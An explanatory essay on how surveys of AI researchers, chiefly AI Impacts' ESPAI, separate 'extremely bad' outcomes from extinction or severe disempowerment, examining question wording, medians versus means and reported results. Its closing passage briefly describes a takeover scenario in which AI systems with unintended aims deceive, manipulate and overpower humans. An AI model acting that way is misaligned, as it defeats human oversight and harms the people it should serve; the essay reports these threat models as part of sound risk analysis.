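# How surveys of AI researchers separate extremely bad outcomes from human extinction

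## The surveys and the outcomes they ask about

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, has run it since 2016 to find out when researchers expect AI to reach human-level abilities and how good or bad they expect the results to be for humanity. Its best-known finding is 5%, which news outlets usually present as researchers' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, was typical of the coverage in January 2024, when AI Impacts released the 2023 results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the other headlines as variations on the same theme.

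AI Impacts has never asked researchers for the probability of extinction alone, but two kinds of question in its surveys mention extinction. In the older kind, which dates from 2016, respondents split 100% between five long-run effects of advanced AI, the worst of which is labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example there, so respondents can include other comparably bad outcomes. In the newer kind, added in 2022, respondents give one probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The data don't show whether a researcher who answers 5% means 5% for extinction or, for example, 0.1% for extinction and 4.9% for a future in which people live on without any say in what happens to them.

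AI Impacts chose the broad phrase deliberately. Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the team cares about scenarios that amount to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. She acknowledges that the answers leave it unclear how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents raised other risks in their written comments and AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about other things. Shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead, especially if people associate extinction with different causes than disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, still discusses the answers under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause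 Human Extinction?"

### Four outcomes

Literal extinction means that no human is left alive. An engineered virus could cause it by killing everyone, including submarine crews and people on remote islands.

Severe disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. For example, machines might run the economy, the armies and the governments while billions of people live on, perhaps in comfort, but unable to change what the machines do by vote, strike or revolt. AI Impacts gives respondents no fuller definition than the phrase itself. The words "similarly permanent and severe" exclude a loss of control that people could reverse in twenty years, and mass unemployment under governments that still answer to voters. It is less clear whether they cover a comfortable life under machine rule. One respondent may count it because they regard it as nearly as bad as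 extinction, while another may find the comparison absurd and leave it out.

Existential catastrophe is a wider term, which philosophers use for extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance made impossible to remove would qualify. Humanity would survive and some humans would still hold power, so a respondent could reasonably doubt whether "disempowerment of the human species" covers this case.

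A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that humanity may survive, such as a war with AI-designed weapons that kills a billion people but leaves survivors who rebuild. Forecasting studies often set the threshold at the death of 10% of all people, which today means more than 800 million. Other researchers set it far lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgments of 272 AI experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The COVID-19 pandemic exceeded both figures several times over. Two surveys that report a probability of "catastrophe" can therefore differ by a factor of 800 in the number of deaths that counts as one.

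These outcomes overlap. Extinction and severe disempowerment are both existential catastrophes, and a global catastrophe becomes existential if the survivors never recover. Everyday usage blurs the distinctions further. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", short for "existential risk", only for extinction by AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) uses "existential risk" for the ESPAI phrase, which includes disempowerment. A news story can switch between outcomes within a few lines. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which could, but need not, end in extinction.

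For anyone deciding what to do about AI, the most important distinction is between harm that people can recover from and harm that they can't. Aviation became safe largely because investigators found the causes of crashes and regulators then changed the rules for every other aircraft. The same method would work after an AI disaster that killed a million people, terrible as that would be. It wouldn't work after extinction, because nobody would be left to use it, or after permanent disempowerment, because people would have no means of acting on what they learned, even if they understood exactly what went wrong.

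The distinction between survivable and irreversible outcomes also affects how anyone could estimate the odds. Survivable disasters leave a record, and a long enough record shows how often they happen. An irreversible loss of humanity's future has no past cases and could happen only once. That is one reason researchers' guesses get so much attention here, though they are weak evidence. It is also why the mixture of outcomes inside the 5% matters. Suppose two researchers each put 10% on an "extremely bad" result. The first is thinking of disasters that humanity survives, so she has grounds to favour incident reporting, liability law and emergency planning, which all improve with experience. The second is thinking of irreversible outcomes and needs safeguards that work the first time.

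### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts recruits people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Most machine learning research appears at conferences, and for the first rounds the team contacted researchers who had published at two of the most prominent, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people.

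| Round | Where the invited researchers had published | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 2,778 |
| 2024 | "top AI venues" | 1,580 |

Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers at the four new venues thought differently, which could have distorted comparisons between years. The 58% of respondents in 2023 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

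To keep the topic from affecting who takes part, the team says in its invitation only that the survey is about "the future of AI progress", and it pays respondents, about $50 each in 2023. About 15% of the people it contacted that year took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts leaves the conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES, out of its list of venues. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, so the answers lean towards junior researchers. She is right about the venues. The survey covers people who publish technical AI research and mostly misses what specialists in the social effects of AI think about the severity of harm. A lean towards junior researchers would matter less than it might seem, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability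 respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes.

Much of the survey concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a hypothetical technology that exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people adopt. HLMI could therefore exist while most people still went to work. In aggregate, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

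The definition matters for estimates of extinction risk because the five-category question requires respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The single-probability questions, called direct questions from here on, make no such assumption and refer only to future AI advances. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that HLMI ever arrives, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad result if it does, should count only a 5% risk from HLMI when answering a direct question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023. He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher takes HLMI as a given, and that people could use almost any answer to a question that assumes it to support an alarming conclusion.

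Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being told how it would happen, what the imagined AI could do or when it could do it. Grace replied that whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern is worth at least one survey. That is a fair reason to ask, but it doesn't answer van Erven's objection. The missing mechanism is a particular problem for anyone interested in severity, because one respondent can picture a pandemic and another a slow surrender of decisions to machines, and readers can't distinguish the two from the percentages they give.

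Some critics attribute the framing to AI Impacts' funding. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that considers AI a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular donor.

To fit in more questions, the team sends most questions to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents. But everyone who took the survey received the five-category question and, near the end, one of three versions of the direct question. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version, 661 answered one about human inability to control AI systems, and 655 answered one limited to the next 100 years. Some readers have wrongly concluded from the use of subsets that people skipped the extinction questions, or that only a handful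 answered them. Because the team assigns the three versions at random, the groups should differ only by chance, so a clear difference between their answers is probably due to the wording.

No respondent answered more than one version of the direct question, so nobody can check whether the same person would have given a lower number for the narrower version. But researchers can compare each person's answer to the five-category question with their answer to whichever direct question they received.

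### Median and mean

AI Impacts reports most results as medians, and often as means too. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Suppose five researchers put the chance of some disaster at 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the highest answer rises to 95%, the mean rises to 23% but the median stays at 5%.

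The invented numbers are close to the real ones. For the general version of the direct question in 2023, Kauk gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up. "Researchers think there is a 5% chance" is a poor summary, even without the words "of extinction", because half of the respondents answered 5% or more, half answered 5% or less, and many answers were far from 5%.

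Medians also make it hard to divide up a risk, because they don't necessarily add up. Each respondent's five percentages must sum to 100%, but the 2016 medians for the five categories, which appear in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), are 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which sum to 80%. This happens because the middle person for one category is usually not the middle person for the next. For the same reason, subtracting one survey's median for extinction from another's median for "extinction or disempowerment" doesn't give the risk of disempowerment. Means do add up, provided that the same people answered every part.

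### How current the answers are

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds in October 2025. Respondents filled in the first questionnaire between June and August 2022 and the second in October 2023.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. At the end of October 2025, Grace described its results as "coming soon". AI Impacts has since announced them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which summarizes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement contains no probabilities for extinction, disempowerment or extremely bad outcomes. It also calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems to conflict with the 2,778 respondents AI Impacts lists for its 2023 survey.

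Most discussion of the 5% still relies on the 2023 answers, which predate the AI progress of 2024 to 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the general direct question with a Harvard audience, who gave much higher numbers. It lists that progress among the likely reasons for the difference.

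## The question that splits 100% between five outcomes

AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents answer by dividing 100% between five kinds of impact. The best is "extremely good", for which the label gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example, and the worst is "extremely bad", for which the example is human extinction. The three middle categories, "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad", have no examples.

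The question's wording has stayed the same since 2016, so the answers show how opinion about the worst outcomes has changed since before the current AI boom. It's also the only ESPAI question where respondents put probabilities on milder harm and on extinction-like outcomes side by side. But it's a fairly poor tool for finding out how researchers divide the risk by severity, mostly because of what respondents can put in the three middle categories.

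### The version from 2012

The question is older than the ESPAI. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people and got 170 answers. It used almost the same question and the same five categories, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the label of the worst category as "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". No other category had a note in brackets, and the questionnaire didn't explain what an existential catastrophe was.

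The respondents came from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human abilities), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. The last five columns of the table show the mean percentage each group gave each category.

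| Group | Answers | Response rate | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 49% | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 | 65% | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

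The overall 18% for existential catastrophe mostly reflects the views of conference attendees, who gave 115 of the 170 answers. Weighting each group by its number of answers gives about 22% for the attendees and about 7% for the Greek researchers and the most cited authors combined. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and one was about the risks of general AI, so presumably many attendees came because they were already interested in the subject. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors more closely resemble the people AI Impacts later surveyed, but only 55 of them answered.

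Most of the people invited to take the survey did not respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents and got three more answers. They compared these with the rest only on the expected date of HLMI, so the comparison doesn't show whether non-respondents worried less about catastrophe.

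In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom add the two worst categories together and report a chance of "about one in three" that the development turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Respondents gave 18% to existential catastrophe and 13% to lesser harm, but the abstract doesn't include these separate figures.

### From "existential catastrophe" to "e.g. human extinction"

For the 2016 survey, Grace and her co-authors replaced the words in brackets with "e.g. human extinction" and added an example to the best category. They also used a stricter definition of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* defines it as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

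Taken literally, the new label covers more. In the older version, the term in brackets defined the category, so a respondent who knew the term would have chosen a different category for a war that killed two billion people but left survivors to rebuild. With "e.g.", extinction is only an example, and respondents decide for themselves what else is bad enough to count.

In practice the change may have had the opposite effect. "Existential catastrophe" is a philosopher's term, and a Greek computer scientist who first met it in 2013 could easily have taken it to mean any enormous disaster. Human extinction is easier to understand, and a respondent given only that example may count nothing milder. The team itself seems to have thought of extinction as a measure of how bad an outcome would have to be. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the category once as AI being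 "extremely bad on net" and once as outcomes near "'human extinction' levels of bad", but respondents saw neither description.

These averages can't show which effect was stronger. In 2016 the mean for the worst category was 9%, close to the 6% and 8% from Müller and Bostrom's two technical groups. But the definition of HLMI, the respondents and the year had changed along with the label, and no one has shown each label to a random half of the same sample. Because the two effects pull in opposite directions, they could also have cancelled out in the averages.

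The new examples also made the scale lopsided. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, but "rapid growth in human flourishing" is a much less extreme good outcome. The twentieth century arguably qualifies, since average life expectancy roughly doubled. In every round, researchers on average give "extremely good" a higher probability than "extremely bad", but this doesn't mean they think utopia is likelier than extinction, because some may only expect progress like the twentieth century's.

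### The answers from 2016 to 2023

In late 2019, between the first two rounds of the ESPAI, a separate team asked researchers from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, about the same five categories (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). The team also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016. The table shows the median percentage for each category in each survey, with the mean in brackets where available.

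| Survey | Answers | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad | Sum of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 355 | 20 (27) | 25 (30) | 20 (20) | 10 (14) | 5 (9) | 80 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 373 | 20 | 27 | 16 (18) | 10 (16) | 2 (7) | 75 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 559 | 10 (24) | 20 (26) | 15 (18) | 10 (17) | 5 (14) | 60 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,704 | 10 (23) | 25 (29) | 20 (21) | 15 (18) | 5 (9) | 75 |

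There is no row for 2024 because AI Impacts has announced that round without giving figures for this question.

The 2% from 2019 is unusually low. This may be because Zhang and colleagues gave most respondents a definition of HLMI that is easier to meet: machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A weaker technology should look less dangerous. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against direct comparison for similar reasons. But the people whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted from 2016 got the old definition, and their overall optimism didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. That group was small, so the definition could still have mattered somewhat. The low figure may also reflect who answered, or a real drop in concern.

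Over the period, the median for "extremely good" halved from 20% to 10%, while its mean fell only from 27% to 23%. The median for "extremely bad" ended where it had started. Its mean rose to 14% in 2022 and then fell back to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. These declines are surprising because the 2022 survey closed in August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey followed a year of public alarm about AI in which researchers also moved their forecasts for HLMI 13 years earlier.

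Part of the fall may reflect a difference in who answered. In 2023 about 97% of participants answered this question, compared with 559 of 738 (76%) in 2022, when AI Impacts notes that some responses were partial. Even if all 179 people who didn't answer in 2022 had put 0% on the worst category, that year's mean would have been about 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023, so missing answers can't explain the whole drop in the mean. They could in principle explain the drop in the share of respondents who gave that category at least 10%, because the 2022 share would then have been about 36%, slightly below the 38% of 2023.

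Because means can be added, they give a first rough picture of how researchers divide the risk. In 2023 the two bad categories totaled 27%, including 9% for "extremely bad", so about a third of the probability of a bad outcome went to the worst category. That share was 39% in 2016, 30% in 2019 and 45% in 2022. Müller and Bostrom's technical groups fall in the same range, at 32% and 38%. The people at the general intelligence conferences were far above it. They put 67% of their probability of a bad outcome on existential catastrophe, though they weren't much more pessimistic about lesser harm than the technical groups.

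The two bad categories totaled 31% in both the 2022 survey and Müller and Bostrom's survey ten years earlier, but reporting only the total would hide a difference in how respondents divided it. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 18% to the worst category and 13% to the other, while the 2022 respondents gave 14% to the worst and 17% to the other.

### Why the medians don't describe anyone

Unlike the means, the medians don't add up to 100%. In 2022 they added up to only 60%. An invented example with three respondents shows why.

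| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Moderate | 15 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Pessimist | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Median | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Mean | 30 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

Each of the three gives the largest share of probability to a different category. The median of a column doesn't depend on how large its highest number is, so the optimist's 75, the moderate's 60 and the pessimist's 40 all drop out. The resulting row of medians contains only small numbers and matches none of the three answers. It agrees with the moderate's answer in four of the five categories, but its figure for "good" is far below the moderate's 60.

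Rescaling the medians to add up to 100 makes them more misleading. The 5% for the worst category would become about 6% in 2016 and 8% in 2022, an apparent rise caused entirely by changes in the other categories' medians. Ratios between medians are misleading too. A median of 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad" doesn't mean that researchers think survivable harm is twice as likely as irreversible harm.

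### How far apart the individuals are

A median of 5% can also be misread as the share of respondents who predicted the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises the 2016 result as a survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". AI Impacts contacted 1,634 people, of whom about a fifth replied, and the 5% is the probability given by the median respondent. Zhang and colleagues make a similar mistake in an appendix, where they describe a median of 2% as "2% noting it could lead to human extinction". That phrase also omits the "e.g.", which reduces a broad category to extinction alone.

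Individual answers vary widely rather than clustering around 5%. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) charted the 2016 answers with one column for each person, and she made another such chart after the next round. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes the most notable change as being at the pessimistic end of the chart, where the share of people who put at least 50% on extremely bad outcomes grew from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Those 9% account for at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% mean in 2022.

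In 2022, 25% of respondents gave the worst category 0%. Some of them presumably think such an outcome is impossible. Others may have meant a chance too small to include when the five answers had to add up to 100%. Grace writes in her AI Impacts FAQ that it wouldn't surprise her if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. This makes no difference to the median, but it weakens any claim that a quarter of researchers rule out extinction.

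In the 2023 round, 58% of respondents put at least 5% on the worst category, 38% put at least 10% and 10% put at least 25%. The median has been so stable partly because about 20% of respondents answered from 5% up to just under 10%, and the middle of the ranking falls within this group. Most of them probably wrote exactly 5, because people like round numbers. To move the median off 5%, about eight in every hundred respondents would have had to drop below 5%, or twelve in every hundred rise to 10% or more.

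The median was much closer to jumping in 2022, when 48% of respondents answered 10% or more. If a dozen others had raised their answers to 10%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%. Journalists would have written very different headlines, though hardly anyone had changed their mind. The share of respondents above a chosen level is a better guide to changes in opinion than the median, and that share changed quite a lot between 2022 and 2023.

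The 5% median doesn't hold for every group of researchers either. Seniority makes little difference by most measures, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists one group in which fewer than half gave the worst category at least 5%. Among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more, the share was 48%, so their median must be below 5%. Among people with more than 10,000 citations it was 56%, so the difference seems more related to years in the field than to eminence.

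Many respondents also took both ends of the scale seriously, so dividing researchers into those who fear AI and those who don't would misdescribe most of them. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but nearly half of this group still put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least 5% on extremely good ones.

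A single optimism score may be fine for tracking the general mood, but it can't show how severe the outcomes respondents expect are. Zhang and colleagues scored the five categories from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad", multiplied each category's score by the probability a respondent gave it, and added the results. The median was 0.59, about halfway between neutral and "on balance good". On this scale, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of flourishing scores 0, the same as someone who is certain that HLMI will make no difference. Extinction also counts as only twice as bad as an outcome that is "on balance bad".

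### What respondents can put in each category

The worst category can include extinction, permanent disempowerment, an unshakeable dictatorship, or a future of mass suffering that some people would consider worse than extinction. The label doesn't require the outcome to be permanent. The words "in the long run" encourage respondents to think of permanent outcomes, but someone who regards the death of half of humanity as extremely bad, whatever comes afterwards, isn't misreading the question. Grace and colleagues think that most of the probability in this category belongs to extinction or comparable disempowerment, because questions that ask about those outcomes directly get similar answers.

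"On balance bad" is even vaguer, because it only requires the harm to outweigh the benefit by any amount. Grace describes the 31% that the 2022 respondents put on the two bad categories together as the probability of AI making the world "markedly worse", but a respondent could also use the milder category for a world that is only slightly more unequal than it would otherwise have been. Earlier questions may also have affected which harms respondents had in mind. In 2023, about half of them had already answered questions about misinformation, inequality and similar harms when they reached this one.

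The "more or less neutral" outcome got an average of 21% in 2023. That's a strange amount to put on no net effect from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents may expect huge benefits and huge harms that cancel out. Others may expect HLMI to exist without being used much, which the definition allows. And some may have used the middle of the scale to say that they had no idea. The percentages look the same in all three cases, although the first involves enormous harm and the second hardly any.

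Respondents could disagree about where to put a disaster that humanity survives. Suppose a terrorist group uses HLMI to design a virus, and the pandemic kills 100 million people, a little over 1% of everyone alive. Over the next fifty years, HLMI also produces cures for most cancers and most heart disease. About 60 million people now die each year, so if the new medicine postponed a tenth of those deaths, it would help more people within 17 years than the pandemic killed. A respondent who compares these numbers would choose "on balance good", or even "extremely good", because rapid growth in human flourishing followed. Another might refuse to weigh cures for some people against the deaths of others, and choose "on balance bad".

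Without the cures, the same pandemic still kills 100 million people, and by the end of the century population and incomes are back where they would have been anyway. A respondent who takes "in the long run" to mean where humanity ends up could fairly call this "more or less neutral". One who takes "overall impact" to include everything that happens along the way would say "on balance bad", since so many people died and nobody gained. A third might well say "extremely bad", because the pandemic killed more people than the Second World War. The death toll is the same as before, but the natural answer is lower on the scale, purely because the survivors' descendants are no better off.

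In a third future, no one dies, but companies and governments hand over one decision after another to machines until people can no longer take any of them back. Everybody is healthier, richer and better entertained than before, but will never again have a say in anything important. This future fits the example for the best category almost word for word. Many people who study the subject would put it in the worst category, because humanity has permanently lost control over its future. Two respondents could therefore agree on every detail of this future, and on how likely it is, and still enter its probability at opposite ends of the scale.

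Because of these cases, the probability a respondent puts on the two bad categories can differ from the probability they give to a disaster. A researcher could be certain that HLMI will at some point cause 100 million deaths, expect the benefits to outweigh them, and put 0% on both bad categories without contradiction. In 2019, 11% of respondents put a total of 100% on the two good categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could be a sign of overconfidence. It may well be, since those respondents left no probability for extinction, but they hadn't necessarily ruled out catastrophes that humanity recovers from.

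Respondents judge only the impact of HLMI, so their answers leave out any pandemic or war that a less capable system helps to cause before HLMI exists. The 2023 forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, more than two decades later. A researcher who expected several such disasters in that time, each with millions of deaths, would have had no category to put them in.

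## The direct questions about extinction or severe disempowerment

Grace, who ran the survey, wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the levels of badness in the five-category question, such as "extremely bad", "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". She therefore added two questions to the 2022 round that ask directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, and the team added a third in 2023.

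### Three versions of one question

All three versions ask for a single probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a deadline.

| Version | Cause | Deadline | First used |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 2022 |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2022 |
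| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 2023 |

The 2022 results are based on far fewer answers than those of 2023, because only 311 people, 42% of that year's respondents, answered either version. The table combines figures from the preprint and the journal paper by Grace and colleagues. "Middle half" is the difference in percentage points between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list.

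| Version and year | Answers | Median | Mean | Middle half | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 19 points | – |
| Control, 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 29 points | – |
| General, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Control, 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| 100-year, 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

These are the latest answers from the ESPAI, as no figures for 2024 have been released. Opinion may well have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though that question was about policy rather than probability.

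The paper describes the last column in two ways. In the text, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance "greater than 10%", but they write "at least a 10% chance" in the abstract and "10% or higher" in the matching chart. The text must be wrong, because if 51% of the people who got the control version had answered more than 10%, the median answer would also be more than 10%, and it is exactly 10%. The difference matters because many respondents answered 10%.

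It also means that the medians make the general and control versions look further apart than they are. The control version's median is twice the general version's, but the shares answering 10% or more are 51% and 47%. If about 40 of the 1,321 people who got the general version had raised their answers to 10%, its median would have been 10% too. Grace suspected something like this in 2022, noting that the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%".

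The width of the middle half of the answers shows how many people answered far above the median. No answer is below 0%, so the general version's width of 19 points means that a quarter of the people who got it answered 19% or more. For the control version, a quarter answered 29% or more.

Answers to the two older versions hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, while the mean for "extremely bad" in the five-category question fell from 14% to 9%. The 2022 mean for the general version has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a small fall could have gone unnoticed, though a five-point fall probably would not have.

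### Whether "extremely bad" meant extinction

Grace published her first interpretation of the results on 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed. The direct questions had also produced high numbers, so she thought the older answers "were not just catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues make the same argument more cautiously, writing that the closeness of the answers "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had imagined were extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

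If respondents had been thinking mostly of survivable disasters when they assigned a probability to the worst category, they should have given much lower numbers when asked only about permanent ones. But the medians for the direct questions were 5%, 10% and 5%, no lower than the 5% median for the worst category.

The means are harder to explain this way. In 2023 the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general version of the direct question, although extinction or severe disempowerment is, if anything, the narrower outcome. Some of the gap could come from respondents who expect a catastrophe from AI less capable than HLMI, which only the direct questions cover. The format probably matters too. In the five-category question, respondents have to take each percentage point they give the worst outcome from another category, while a direct question requires only one estimate.

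That leaves the inference rather weak, because nobody knows how much the single-box format raises people's answers, and the published averages fit very different amounts. The general version's mean is 1.8 times the mean for "extremely bad". If the format multiplies answers by 1.8, all the probability given to "extremely bad" could have been for extinction or something similar. If it multiplies them by 3.6, only half of it was, and the rest was for lesser harm.

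Another problem is that the same people answered both questions. Someone who had entered 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" saw a question about extinction a few minutes later, and may have entered 5% again just to be consistent.

The direct questions are more useful on their own than for interpreting answers to the older one. At least half of the people who got each version gave a probability of 5% or more to an outcome described in the question as permanent. A pandemic followed by recovery doesn't fit that description, however many people it kills. Many respondents therefore take irreversible outcomes seriously, whatever they meant by "extremely bad" in the older question.

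The later FAQ by AI Impacts says that the share of the probability for literal extinction may be low. This is mostly compatible with the journal paper, because the paper separates permanent losses from lesser harm, while the FAQ separates extinction from everything else. Nearly all of the probability could be for permanent losses other than extinction. Still, the FAQ mentions "other extremely bad scenarios" alongside disempowerment, which makes it a partial retreat from the paper's inference.

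Some written comments and an impression of what AI researchers usually worry about suggest that the share is low, but this evidence is too weak to support a numerical estimate.

### What the word "or" hides

Extinction and disempowerment are mutually exclusive, since people have to exist to be disempowered. A careful respondent's answer is therefore the sum of their probabilities, and the results include only the total.

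A respondent's probability of extinction can't be higher than their probability of "extinction or disempowerment". If every respondent had also given a figure for extinction alone, then for the general version of the question, the median of those figures could have been at most 5% and the mean at most 16.2%. Both could also have been 0%, since the results would look the same if every respondent had meant disempowerment only. A headline that gives researchers' chance of extinction as 5% presents the highest possible median as the actual one.

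Reading an answer as the combined probability of extinction and disempowerment assumes that the respondent considered both. "Human extinction" comes first in the phrase and is much easier to picture than "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a hurried respondent could easily answer for extinction alone. The results mix answers about extinction alone with answers about both outcomes, in unknown proportions.

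Even people who know the wording well shorten it. In her 2022 post, Grace called the outcome "x-risk" when she reported the control version and "human extinction" when she reported the general version, and gave the full phrase in footnotes. She found it odd that the control version had the higher median. A reader commented that the gap had not surprised them at first, because x-risk is the broader category, and that they learned only from the footnotes that both terms stood for the same outcome.

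Other authors report the answers as extinction risk without noting that the question also covered severe disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean for the 100-year version as "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years" and sets it beside estimates by well-known individuals, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It then warns that the definition of "doom" varies between existential catastrophe, human extinction and permanent disempowerment, a warning that also applies to its own survey figure.

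AI Impacts defends asking about extinction and severe disempowerment together by saying that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes. That seems right for someone deciding whether AI deserves serious attention at all, since either outcome would end humanity's control over its future. It's less convincing for someone choosing between precautions. Sealed refuges with food and medicine might save some people from an engineered virus, but they would do nothing against machines that already run the economy.

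### Readings of "severe disempowerment"

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes versions of two common accounts of how humanity could lose control to AI. In the first, a takeover, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes AI systems that develop unintended aims, "deceive, manipulate, and overpower humans" to achieve them, and could eventually take over the world. In the second, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors call gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and other parts of society without a takeover, and the danger comes from the way these parts interact.

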